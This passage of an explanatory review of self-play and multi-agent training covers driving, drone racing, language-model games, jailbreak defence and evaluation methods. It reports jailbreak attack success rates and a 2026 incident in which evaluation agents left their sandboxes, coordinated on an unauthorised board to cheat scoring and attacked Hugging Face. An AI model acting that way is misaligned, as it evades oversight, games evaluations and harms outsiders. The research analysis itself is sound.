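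In the table, collisions that the policy did not cause rose from 0.6% of scenes without human data to 1.3% with 30 minutes of it. The human-anchored policy drives more slowly, so replayed drivers probably ran into it more often, where real drivers would usually have braked.

Replays can also be too easy, because a replayed driver keeps going whatever the other car does. On CARLA, the Tartu policy sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle, met an oncoming car and stopped. The other car stopped too, and neither moved again, a stand-off that can't happen with a replayed driver.

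Cornelisse and colleagues showed the problem by training some policies directly against replayed drivers. These policies did best on the replay test, causing collisions in only 0.2–0.3% of scenes, but that rose to 0.8–1.2% when they drove among copies of themselves. They had apparently learned to avoid traffic that doesn't respond to them, which takes different skills from driving among cars that do.

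Even on this imperfect test, the human-anchored policies did worse when scenes required more interaction. They caused collisions in 2.1–2.8% of the 200 most difficult scenes. Some of these may have been unavoidable, because a replayed driver cut in abruptly.

### Does the other traffic need to learn?

In self-play, the policy practises for a very long time and the traffic around it also learns. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from a team at the carmaker Xiaomi EV, helps to separate the effects of the two. The system first trains a "teacher" policy by reinforcement learning in scenes built from recorded traffic. By default, only the teacher's car learns. Most of the other cars follow a simple rule for speed and distance, and pedestrians repeat their recorded movements.

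The teacher, trained without self-play, averaged 93.0 across several nuPlan tests and beat the recorded human drivers on all three sets of scenes. That average is close to Gigaflow's 93.8, although the two figures cover different tests. Long practice in simple traffic can evidently be enough to do well on this benchmark.

The Xiaomi team also let the teacher control some of the surrounding cars, but this self-play version scored only slightly better on nuPlan. The team attributes the small gain to the benchmark, where the other cars are rule-following, so learning to interact with more natural drivers doesn't raise the score. That is plausible, but the gain would also be small if self-play added little, and a benchmark with simple traffic can't distinguish the two explanations. For the same reason, Gigaflow's benchmark results are weaker evidence for self-play in particular, as opposed to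 large amounts of practice.

For real-world deployment, the Xiaomi team uses the self-play version as a teacher. The teacher needs exact information about nearby vehicles, so a second network learns to reproduce its driving from camera images alone. On the road, camera detection errors would add to any weakness in the self-play policy's conventions. Gigaflow's policy largely avoided this problem because the simulator supplied the location of everything around it. The Tartu team lists hidden objects and detection errors among the obstacles to using its policy on a real car.

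### Racing drones

Self-play has also produced policies that fly real drones alongside a person. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained small four-rotor drones to race through seven gates at up to 22 metres per second. Mid-air contact usually ends the race for both drones. Even without contact, the air that one drone pushes down can make another lose height.

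The learner trained in a league, where three quarters of its opponents were its own past versions. The rest came from a fixed pool of 20 policies. Four of these had learned to fly alone and ignored other agents, and the other sixteen came from a run in which four separate policies learned together.

The drones were rewarded for progress towards the next gate and a good race position, and penalised for spinning, coming within 20 cm of another drone, and colliding. Avoiding collisions was therefore not emergent, although Geles and colleagues describe their agents as safe "without explicit safety constraints". Tactics did emerge from training. In a separate test, policies trained with simulated downdraughts sped up to get out from under another drone without being told to. Geles and colleagues also report that the drones learned to block opponents and to yield when overtaking would be unsafe.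 They show a real overtaking manoeuvre in detail but give no figures for how often drones blocked or yielded.

In simulation, the team raced copies of each policy against each other in groups of one to eight drones. Averaged over all group sizes, 23.3% of the league-trained drones crashed, compared with 78.0% of those trained alone. The drones trained alone all chose the same fastest line, so in four-drone races they had an 85% chance of colliding at the first gate. Crowding was still a problem for the league-trained policies, which completed only 56% of the race on average with eight drones, twice as many as in training.

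Good results with familiar partners can be misleading. The four policies that had trained together almost never collided when they raced each other, because each had learned a different line through the course. When each raced copies of itself, the drones completed only about 60% of the race. The copies were unfamiliar opponents, since no policy had trained with another drone that followed the same line.

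The league-trained policy was safer than the solo policies and only slightly slower. In 64,000 simulated races with mixed opponents, its laps averaged 4.96 seconds, compared with 4.93 for the solo policies. The solo policies won the most races because those that survived were fastest, so a team that cared only about first place might choose them despite the crashes.

### Racing a champion

The opponent in the real races was Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss drone racing champion. The table shows the average share of the three laps that each side completed before crashing or finishing.

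| Race | Number of races | League-trained drones | Schaepper |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drone against Schaepper | 5 | 100% | 53% |
| Three drones against Schaepper | 4 | 92% | 58% |

The policy and Schaepper both completed every solo trial without crashing. The best league-trained drone finished in 16.07 seconds and Schaepper in 17.11. In the races, the drones beat him almost every time. He finished second once, after two of the drones collided with each other. One drone touched his in the one-against-one races, and none did in the other races.

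Geles and colleagues conclude that Schaepper took more risks when he fell behind, while the policy's behaviour didn't depend on its position in the race. Schaepper said that falling behind early forces a pilot onto riskier lines. But a system of 42 cameras also gave the policy the position and speed of every competitor, including those behind it, while Schaepper saw only the view from his own drone.

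The races show that a policy trained entirely in simulation can fly real drones near a person without further training, but they are weaker evidence that it can avoid people. Geles and colleagues note that in earlier one-against-one races, there was almost no risk of a collision once the autonomous drone was ahead. The same applies here, since Schaepper usually flew behind the drones and often crashed before the end. A harder test would start the drones behind several human pilots, so they had to overtake people who could block them or change course.

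## Do language-model agents show the same behaviour?

A racing drone trains in a simulator that calculates the effect of each movement. A language model produces only text, so self-play needs something that turns the text into moves and decides who won. An ordinary program can do both in a simple game, and it can check the answer to a programming problem by running the code. No ordinary program can reliably decide whether a reply is harmful, so researchers use another language model as the judge, and any errors it makes affect the score.

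AlphaZero began self-play with random weights, but a language model has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing. This makes it hard to call its behaviour emergent. A model that bluffs at poker after self-play may have learned to do so by playing or from a poker manual in its earlier training data.

### Text games against a copy

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models by self-play on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (poker with a three-card deck) and a simple negotiation game. The same model plays both sides, and its instructions state which side it is on. At each turn, it writes out its reasoning and then a move, which a game program reads to update the game. The winner gets a reward of 1 and the loser −1, or both get 0 for a draw. Training reinforces the winner's whole text, including the reasoning.

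Some games favour one side. The training program therefore keeps a running average $b_{G,p}$ of the results for each game $G$ and side $p$, and reinforces a response according to

$$A = R_p - b_{G,p}$$

where $R_p$ is that side's result. Suppose the player who starts at noughts and crosses averages 0.3, so the other player averages −0.3. A draw then counts as −0.3 for the starter and 0.3 for the other player. A single average over both sides would always be zero, and training would reward the starter for an advantage that has nothing to do with its moves. When the researchers removed the separate averages, the model's reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and it ended up writing bare moves. They call this "thinking collapse".

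The team then tested the models on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and general reasoning, none of which involved games. For comparison, it trained other copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model. The table gives average scores in percent.

| Model | Before | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
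| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Only base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, made large gains. The other two models gained 2.0 and 1.4 points. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to reason at length and answer in the requested form, which ordinary training also teaches.

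This can't easily explain everything, because models that practised the same games against a fixed opponent improved less. One of them, trained against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, won none of its games early on and 62.5% near the end. But the fixed opponent may simply have been too strong at the start.

The self-play model won about 51% of its games against a version of itself from 16 training steps earlier. Liu, Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that the opponent remained challenging. The win rate is weak evidence of progress, since the agents in *Territory Paint Wars* also stayed near 50% against each other while their play against outsiders collapsed.

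Even results against outside opponents depend heavily on the opponent. A model trained only on negotiation won 98.6% of its games against Gemini-2.0-Flash at Pig Dice, a dice game it had never practised. It won 1.1% of its games against models trained only on poker or only on noughts and crosses.

### Setting problems for a copy

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model both sets programming problems and solves them. Each problem consists of a program, an input and an output. As the proposer, the model usually writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. As the solver, it must work out the missing part. If that part is the program, the solver is given some example inputs and outputs, and its program must also produce the right outputs for inputs it wasn't given.

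The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. If $\bar r$ is the share of its attempts that succeed, the proposer earns

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A problem that the solver gets right in one of eight attempts gives the proposer a reward of 0.875, and one it gets right in four of eight gives 0.5. Zhao and colleagues describe moderately difficult problems as the most rewarding, but the formula gives the highest reward for the hardest problems that the solver occasionally solves. In the earlier Alice and Bob experiments, Alice was rewarded when Bob failed, whereas here the proposer gets no reward for a problem the solver never solves. This is sensible because a program can scramble its input so thoroughly that an answer exists but nobody could realistically find it.

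Self-play raised Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-selected problems. Its mathematics score improved most, from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on programs. Larger models gained more, with increases of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters and 13.2 at 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 for a method that used human-selected problems.

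The "zero data" in the paper's subtitle refers to the problems, since the models had already learned from human text and code. Practice seems to matter more than the contest between proposer and solver. The full method raised the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B model's score from 39.8 to 46.8, and training only the solver, with no reward for the proposer's role, still raised it to 45.4. *DriveZero* gave a similar result for cars, where long practice in simple traffic did almost as well as self-play.

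Zhao and colleagues also noticed disturbing passages in the Llama model's reasoning. In one, the model gave its aim as "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They call this an "uh-oh moment" and conclude that such training still needs human oversight. The reward checked only the answer and its format, so nothing in training discouraged strange reasoning that led to a correct answer. But a few examples can't show that self-play caused these passages, and the model may have picked up the phrase from science fiction. Testing whether self-play was the cause would require counting such passages before and after training.

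### Training an attacker and a defender together

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, used self-play to make models refuse harmful requests more reliably. One copy of the model, the attacker, rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and another copy, the defender, replies. A judge model decides whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether the reply was a refusal. The defender is rewarded for harmless replies, for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, and the attacker gets the opposite reward. Without the harmless requests, the defender could win by refusing everything.

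The paper proves that at a Nash equilibrium the defender replies safely to every request. In the proof, an unsafe reply scores −1, a refusal 0 and any other safe reply at least 0. If some request always drew an unsafe reply, the attacker could hold the defender to −1 by sending only that request, and at equilibrium the attacker must do at least this well. But the defender could score 0 by refusing everything, so this can't be an equilibrium.

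Real training stops short of equilibrium. Suppose neither player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing its policy. Refusing everything scores at least 0, so the defender's current score is at least $-\varepsilon$. An attacker that switched to a single request $y$ could lower this by at most another $\varepsilon$. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(y, \pi_D(y))\big] \ge -2\varepsilon \quad \text{for every request } y$$

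where $r$ is the defender's score and $\pi_D$ its policy. If no safe reply to $y$ scores more than a refusal, the defender replies unsafely with a probability of at most $2\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is 2%.

The argument therefore still holds when errors are small, but $\varepsilon$ has to cover every possible request, including those the training attacker never tried. Testers can't calculate it, just as they can't calculate KataGo's exact exploitability. Liu, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium. The theorem also guarantees only that replies are safe according to the judge. In one version of their argument, the defender may not refuse harmless requests, so the proof can't rely on a policy of refusing everything. It needs another policy that is always safe, one that can tell harmful requests from harmless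 ones.

During training, the judge rated nearly 100% of the defender's replies harmless. The team then attacked the defender with three existing methods, one of which spreads the attack over several turns of conversation. The table gives each method's success rate (%) before and after self-play.

| Model | Several turns (X-Teaming) | One turn (PAIR) | One turn (AutoDAN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88 → 62 | 30 → 15 | 52 → 45 |
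| Qwen2.5-7B | 88 → 80 | 31 → 19 | 56 → 34 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76 → 66 | 22 → 11 | 17 → 11 |

The multi-turn attack used 50 harmful requests, so the fall from 88% to 80% is a difference of only four requests. The training game consisted of a single request and reply, so the theorem doesn't cover longer conversations. As in Go, a defence that looked almost perfect in training failed against an attacker that wasn't part of training.

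Self-play still worked better than training on a fixed set of attacks. The 14-billion-parameter model originally gave harmful replies to 74% of the disguised harmful requests in one benchmark. Training on fixed attacks reduced this to 51%, and self-play to 37%. Training against a changing defender also made the attacks more varied. When the defender was fixed, 86.3% of the attacks used the same tactic, whereas no tactic exceeded 30% in self-play. A lack of varied attacks had also held back the Go defences.

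### Unfamiliar partners

Few real interactions are as simple as attack and defence. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 contest in which agents met unfamiliar partners whose interests partly conflicted with their own. The agents played friends trying to agree on a pub, merchants haggling over fruit, and workers deciding whether to join a strike. Twenty-five teams wrote programs to manage the model's memory and instructions, but didn't train the model itself. Every agent used the same one, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters.

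Copies of the agent made up most of the players in "resident" tests and a minority in "visitor" tests. Scores from the two resemble self-play and cross-play scores, respectively. The final round used new partners and 14 scenarios that the teams had not seen. On a scale from 0 (worst possible result) to 1 (best), the agents averaged 0.426, and only five were clearly better than a standard baseline agent. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower when a scenario called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

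Several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher in the practice scenarios. Smith and colleagues suspect overfitting, meaning the agents were too closely adapted to those scenarios. Agents can therefore do poorly with strangers even without self-play, because human designers can also tune them to familiar conditions. But Gemma 2 was a small model even in 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of what the strongest models of 2026 can do.

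### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, much more capable agents worked together while taking a cybersecurity evaluation, although OpenAI had meant to isolate each one in its own sandbox, a closed environment. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found in the agents' records.

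Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They most often said they joined to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked so that they could trick it. Some agents ended their own attempts in order to collect information for the others.

Most of the activity came from an unreleased OpenAI model, with GPT-5.6 Sol accounting for roughly 5%. The incident is therefore mainly evidence that copies of one model can coordinate without an approved way to communicate, and much weaker evidence about cooperation with unfamiliar agents. The agents' cooperation also harmed an outsider, as it did when pricing algorithms kept prices high.

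Very little is public about how training led to this. OpenAI says agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. If the boards helped them score better, reinforcement learning would have strengthened the habit, whether or not the training involved self-play. Greenblatt doesn't mention self-play, and the investigation covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, not the causes in their training. METR wants AI companies to investigate how the "motives" behind such incidents arise from training and deployment, according to the news site The Decoder. Until someone does, attributing the behaviour to self-play would be a guess. Copies of a model might also cooperate without having trained together, because the model has learned from human accounts of teamwork.

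### Which findings rest only on analogy?

The attacker-defender experiments provide direct evidence that language models, like Go programs, can lose to attacks they didn't meet in self-play. None of the experiments here asked models from separate self-play runs to cooperate, so we have no direct evidence that language models develop the kind of private conventions that spoiled cooperation in Hanabi. A researcher could test this by training two models in separate runs on a cooperative text game and then having them play together.

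Language models might do better than the Hanabi agents because they start with a shared human language. Liu, Jiang and colleagues also penalise their model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, as Diplodocus's training did in Diplomacy. But thinking collapse shows that self-play can remove ordinary language when only the result is rewarded, and two cooperating copies of a model might replace it with a code of their own.

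We also can't tell from the July incident whether the analogy with goal misgeneralisation holds. The agents acted purposefully, but a badly specified reward could also explain their behaviour. To distinguish the two, we would need to know whether their training rewarded or penalised cheating.

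## How can behaviour be checked before deployment?

Investigators learned how OpenAI's agents had cooperated in July 2026 by reading the agents' records after the attack. Several checks can help developers discover such behaviour before release, and they differ in what a developer can conclude from a good result.

| Check | What a good result supports | Main cost | A failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
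| Play among copies | The policy can do the task when everyone shares its habits | Almost none, as training already produces the score | A private convention |
| Play with separately trained partners | The policy doesn't depend on the habits of one training run | Several more training runs | A convention that every run happens to learn |
| Unfamiliar test population | The policy copes with the kinds of partner in that population | Designing and training the partners | A kind of partner nobody included |
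| Trained attackers | One attack method, with a given amount of computing power, found no weakness | Often a noticeable share of the original training cost | A weakness that a different attacker would find |
| Hiding or changing a cue | The policy uses that cue in the tested scenes | A few simulations | Reliance on a cue nobody thought to change |
| Proof or run-time filter | One precisely stated rule holds if the assumptions are true | Specialist work, and sometimes needless stops | Anything the rule doesn't mention |
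| Staged release with monitoring | Failures are rare with today's users at today's scale | Real people bear the remaining risk | Problems that appear only later or at a larger scale |

### Copies and separately trained partners

Testing a policy with copies of itself is a good way to reveal incompetence. If copies of a driving policy crash into each other, the policy doesn't need to be tested with people. A policy that works well with strangers still needs this check, because its copies may meet after release and get stuck, as copies of policy B did on the narrow road.

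Testing with separately trained partners takes more compute, because each partner needs its own training run. Five runs of a two-player game take five times as much compute as one and give 20 pairings of policies from different runs, if it matters who plays which side. The cross-play matrix of their scores shows which runs produced policies that play badly together. The runs should differ in training method as well as random seed, since the self-play Hanabi agent that did well with partners from other seeds still did badly with people.

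### Melting Pot

Separately trained partners may be more alike than the strangers an agent will meet, because they all learned from the same reward. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of tests in which the designers choose what the strangers are like.

Melting Pot divides each test into a "substrate", which is the physical environment, including the map, objects and rules, and a "background population" of unfamiliar players trained in advance. Developers can train their agents on the substrate as much as they like but never with the background population, and the agents can't keep training during the test. A low score from an agent that did well in training therefore suggests that it has trouble with the unfamiliar players, since it trained in the same environment.

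In Clean Up, for example, players earn rewards by harvesting berries, which stop growing if a river gets too dirty. They earn nothing for cleaning the river. One of the background players cleans only if others are cleaning, so a group of newcomers that waits for somebody else to start will run out of berries. Such background players are built from networks trained to pursue simple goals and short programs that switch between those goals.

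If $m$ of the players come from the group under test, its score is their average return:

$$\bar R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{E}[R_i]$$

The tested agents form the majority in "resident" tests and the minority in "visitor" tests, as in the later Concordia contest. In "universalisation" tests, copies of one agent fill every place. Leibo and colleagues explain why all three are needed using the example of a carmaker that doesn't know whether its cars will be rare or common on the road.

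The first version had 21 substrates for two to sixteen players, and about 85 tests. The team trained agents with three learning algorithms, for a billion steps per agent, and also trained "prosocial" versions that shared their rewards equally.

Some agents did well in training and badly in the tests. In Stag Hunt, prosocial agents trained with two of the algorithms scored about as well in training as their self-interested counterparts, but scored closer to random play when they met strangers. They had practised only with other cooperators, so defectors could exploit them. In Clean Up, however, only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random play, and they usually left the background players better off, so these results don't show that selfish training is safer in general.

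In a game about keeping two chemical cycles running, agents trained with one algorithm did well together and in the other tests, but badly in the universalisation test, where every player was a copy of the same agent. Some had specialised in one part of the work and relied on others to do the rest.

### What the scores can hide

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the set to over 50 substrates and 250 tests. It also added support for players with different roles, such as concert-goers who want to go together but disagree about whether to hear Bach or Stravinsky. In several groups of games, including cooking and capture the flag, trained agents playing with strangers scored close to the level of random play.

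In one cooking test, an agent that moved at random got the best result. The background cooks were competent, and the random agent mostly stayed out of their way, while the trained agents interfered.

Melting Pot usually rescales scores so that random play gets 0 and an agent trained directly on the test gets 1. This can be misleading. In a coin-collecting game, random play did so badly that every trained agent seemed to do well, but when Agapiou and colleagues watched the agents play, they found that none had learned to cooperate. Rankings of algorithms were also unstable. The algorithm that came last in 2021 came first in 2022, probably because the team had added a component that adjusts for differences in the size of rewards.

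### Contests and successors

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition on four of the games. In the final round, 23 teams entered agents for 51 tests with unfamiliar players, and eight teams beat the best earlier result. The winning team wrote separate rules for each game instead of training a network, including a way to tell its own agents from strangers.

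High-scoring teams were often bad for everyone else. In a recording of a game about claiming land, two agents from the same team eliminate the only stranger and divide the territory between them. The contest didn't penalise this because it ranked teams only by their own agents' returns. Trivedi and colleagues recommend measuring the background players' returns too.

The final test was also not entirely new to the teams. In a ten-day practice round, they could adjust their agents after seeing their scores on 12 of the 51 tests. A hidden test becomes less hidden as developers get more feedback from it.

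The organisers' next contest was Concordia, the language-model contest in which Smith and colleagues also suspected overfitting.

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) varies the rules as well as the players. In its version of Clean Up, an agent makes a cleaning tool by picking up two items in order. Seven of the 16 possible pairs each have a different effect, which gives $16!/9!$, or about 58 million, possible sets of rules. Agents can't communicate, but they can keep notes over five rounds with the same rules.

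The researchers tested eight language models, including GPT-6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, mostly in teams of five copies. Opus 5.5 did best. Agents often did better when they discovered the rules, but they didn't reliably keep cooperating. In the cleaning game, fewer and fewer agents did the work. In a second game, where apples regrow only if some are left nearby, every team eventually ate them all. In teams of different models, a single cooperative agent kept the river clean to its own detriment but couldn't stop the apples from running out.

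Each model faced only three sets of rules per game, so small differences between models mean little. Every team failed to preserve the apples, which makes that result more convincing. The failure also occurred among copies of the same model, so unfamiliar partners can't be the whole explanation.

### How much do clean runs prove?

Suppose a policy fails in a fraction $p$ of encounters. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open at 95% confidence:

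$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05$, which is about 2.996. After 10,000 clean runs, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. If one of the runs had failed, the limit would be about 0.047%.

The same formula works for distance. American drivers average 829,000 km per police-reported crash, so a car would need to drive about 2.5 million km without such a crash to show at 95% confidence that it crashes no more often than they do. Gigaflow's policy drove further than this between incidents, but only among copies of itself.

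The trials have to be independent. If a developer runs 1,000 tests on each of ten maps, and whether the policy fails depends only on the map, the 10,000 tests amount to ten trials. If the policy passes them all, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 26%.

They also have to come from the conditions that the policy will face after release. As an invented illustration, suppose all 10,000 clean runs used familiar kinds of driver. After release, 5% of encounters involve an unfamiliar kind, with which the policy fails 20% of the time. Even if the failure rate with familiar drivers is as high as the test allows, the overall rate is

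$$0.95 \times 0.03\% + 0.05 \times 20\% \approx 1\%$$

This is more than 30 times the limit from the test, and almost all of it comes from the unfamiliar drivers. Another million runs with familiar drivers would not reveal the problem, but 14 runs with unfamiliar drivers would have about a 96% chance of producing at least one failure. A developer who knows only that up to 5% of encounters will be with unfamiliar drivers has to allow for failure in all of those encounters, which raises the limit to about 5%.

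With a fixed testing budget, adding new kinds of partner is therefore usually better than repeating the same tests. However, real drivers aren't labelled, so the 5% is a guess that the developer has to check after release.

### Searching for failures

A developer can train an attacker to cause rare failures, for example with approximate best response, rather than wait for them to occur. If the attack fails, the reason may be that the attacker was poorly trained, not that the policy is robust.

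This probably happened in the nine-round Go experiment. Three of the intermediate defended programs seemed unusually robust because the attackers trained against them won relatively few games. But the final attacker could beat every version, including those three. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had probably got stuck on poor strategies. A developer should therefore try several attackers with different starting points and report how much computing power each one used.

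In cooperative tasks, where some partner can nearly always ruin the result, the developer also has to restrict what the attacker may do. In a driving test, for example, a useful attacker would obey traffic law while looking for behaviour that the policy handles badly.

A narrower test is to hide a cue and see whether the policy relies on the information its designers want it to use. When the Tartu team hid the give-way lines, the cars' behaviour barely changed. The test needs no new training, but a network may also change its behaviour simply because a missing input is unfamiliar. Changing the cue is often more informative than hiding it. If the give-way line moves to the other road, the other car should wait, and if a warehouse robot receives a different shelf number, it should drive to that shelf.

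Testing for reliance on a cue requires someone to think of the cue first. Minimax-regret training searches for high-regret levels, which can find revealing scenes automatically if the simulator can produce them. Running the policy in a different simulator can also expose reliance on things nobody thought of as cues. The Tartu cars made no meaningful progress in CARLA until Sisask and colleagues randomly varied how strongly the cars responded to steering and acceleration during training. The earlier policies had relied on the exact response in their own simulator.

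### Proofs and safety filters

Formal verification can check whether a network follows a rule for every input in a specified range, including inputs that no tester would try. In a common type of network, each unit outputs zero unless its input is positive. Once we know which units have positive inputs, the network reduces to a linear formula. A verification program splits the range into these cases, and either shows that the network follows the rule in all of them or finds an input for which it doesn't.

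*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of networks that advise drones how to avoid other aircraft. One property was that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Each network had 300 ReLU units and about 13,000 parameters. By comparison, the Tartu transformer has 638,000 parameters and Gigaflow's network has about 6 million.

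These proofs concern a single decision, but with several agents, each decision changes what the others observe next. One 20-second training episode in Tartu has 32 road users making ten decisions a second, or 6,400 decisions, and a proof would have to cover these sequences from every possible starting position. Proofs about several interacting neural agents have mostly been limited to small networks, few agents and short sequences. If people are involved, the proof also needs an assumption about what they will do.

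A run-time filter is easier to scale because it checks only the next action. Let $h(x)$ be a safety margin that is negative when the situation $x$ is unsafe. The filter allows an action only if

$$h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(x_t)$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. Otherwise, it substitutes the closest action that satisfies the condition. If the margin starts at zero or above, and a permitted action always exists, the margin never becomes negative.

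Suppose a warehouse robot travels at 2 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs 2 metres to stop. With a shelf 5 metres ahead, its margin is 3 metres. Full braking keeps that margin constant, because the gap and the stopping distance shrink together. If the obstacle is an approaching forklift, the margin shrinks even while the robot brakes, so the filter depends on an assumption about the forklift's driver.

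Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained networks to judge safety margins in simulations with up to 1,024 agents (*Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates*). They measured how often the agents stayed safe, which provides evidence from tests but does not prove that the agents would be safe in every situation.

A filter also does not solve other problems. Two robots that meet in a narrow aisle can both stop safely and block it all day. A robot that has misunderstood its goal can take a parcel to the wrong shelf without breaking the rule.

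### Releasing many copies at once

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues, divides failures among agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. All three arise between agents, so a developer can't rule them out by testing one copy alone. The report also lists seven risk factors, including selection pressures, network effects and destabilising dynamics, which concern whole populations of agents.

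When a company releases a thousand copies of one policy, their mistakes are likely to coincide. Suppose each of 1,000 robots has a 0.1% chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, about one robot fails per day. If instead all the robots fail together whenever they meet a particular situation, such as a new kind of floor marking, and this happens on one day in 1,000, the average is still one failure per day. But all the failures occur on the same day, and no robot is left to take over.

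Adding robots to a trial does not make it more likely to reveal a failure that affects every copy at once. At a failure rate of 0.1% per day, 1,000 robots that fail independently would have about 30 failures in 30 days. A shared failure with the same daily rate would have only a 3% chance of appearing, whether the trial used 1,000 robots or ten. If nothing goes wrong, the 30,000 clean robot-days support a claim that the daily rate of independent failures is below 0.01%. For shared failures, the trial provides only 30 independent days, so it can only show that the daily rate is below about 10%.

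Releasing different policies would make shared failures less likely, but those policies might have incompatible conventions. Conventions can also conflict while an update is spreading through a fleet, so the developer should test the old and new versions together before release.

The mix of partners also changes. Policy B completed 94% of its trips with human drivers and 3% with copies of itself. It completes about 93% of its trips if copies make up 1% of the traffic it meets, but fewer than 49% if they make up half. People may also change their behaviour. Once drivers learn that a certain car always stops, some will no longer give way to it.

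Hu, Hady and colleagues (2025) warn in their survey *Adaptability in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that algorithms designed for fixed training conditions often perform worse or fail when the number of agents, their aims or the operating conditions change. Evaluators therefore need to state which mix of partners a test result applies to.

A developer can watch for such changes by releasing the policy in stages. The first stage can be "shadow mode", in which the policy chooses actions but a person or an older system controls the vehicle. This is safe, but nobody can react to the policy's choices because they are never carried out. The next stage might be a few supervised vehicles in one district, followed by more vehicles and more places. Before each stage, the developer should decide which results would stop the expansion and make sure that everyone can return to the previous version.

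Monitoring should include the people around the agent. For a car, it could record how often other drivers brake hard nearby and whether that changes over several months. Each stage should last long enough for people to adapt, because a two-week trial can't show what drivers will have learned about the car after a year.

### Are there official tests?

Melting Pot is a research tool and sets no pass mark, but driving has official tests. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, took effect in 2021. Its guidance describes situations in which another car cuts in, or the car ahead brakes or changes lane and reveals a slower vehicle. The automated car should avoid any collision that a skilled and attentive human driver could have avoided.

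Driving scenarios that specify the other vehicles' movements in advance can test reactions to sudden danger, but they can't show what happens when learned driving policies from two companies have to negotiate who goes first. A testing body could find out by keeping frozen policies from several companies and running each new policy against them. It would also need some policies that no company has seen, and would have to replace them regularly so that companies can't tune their own policies to the test.
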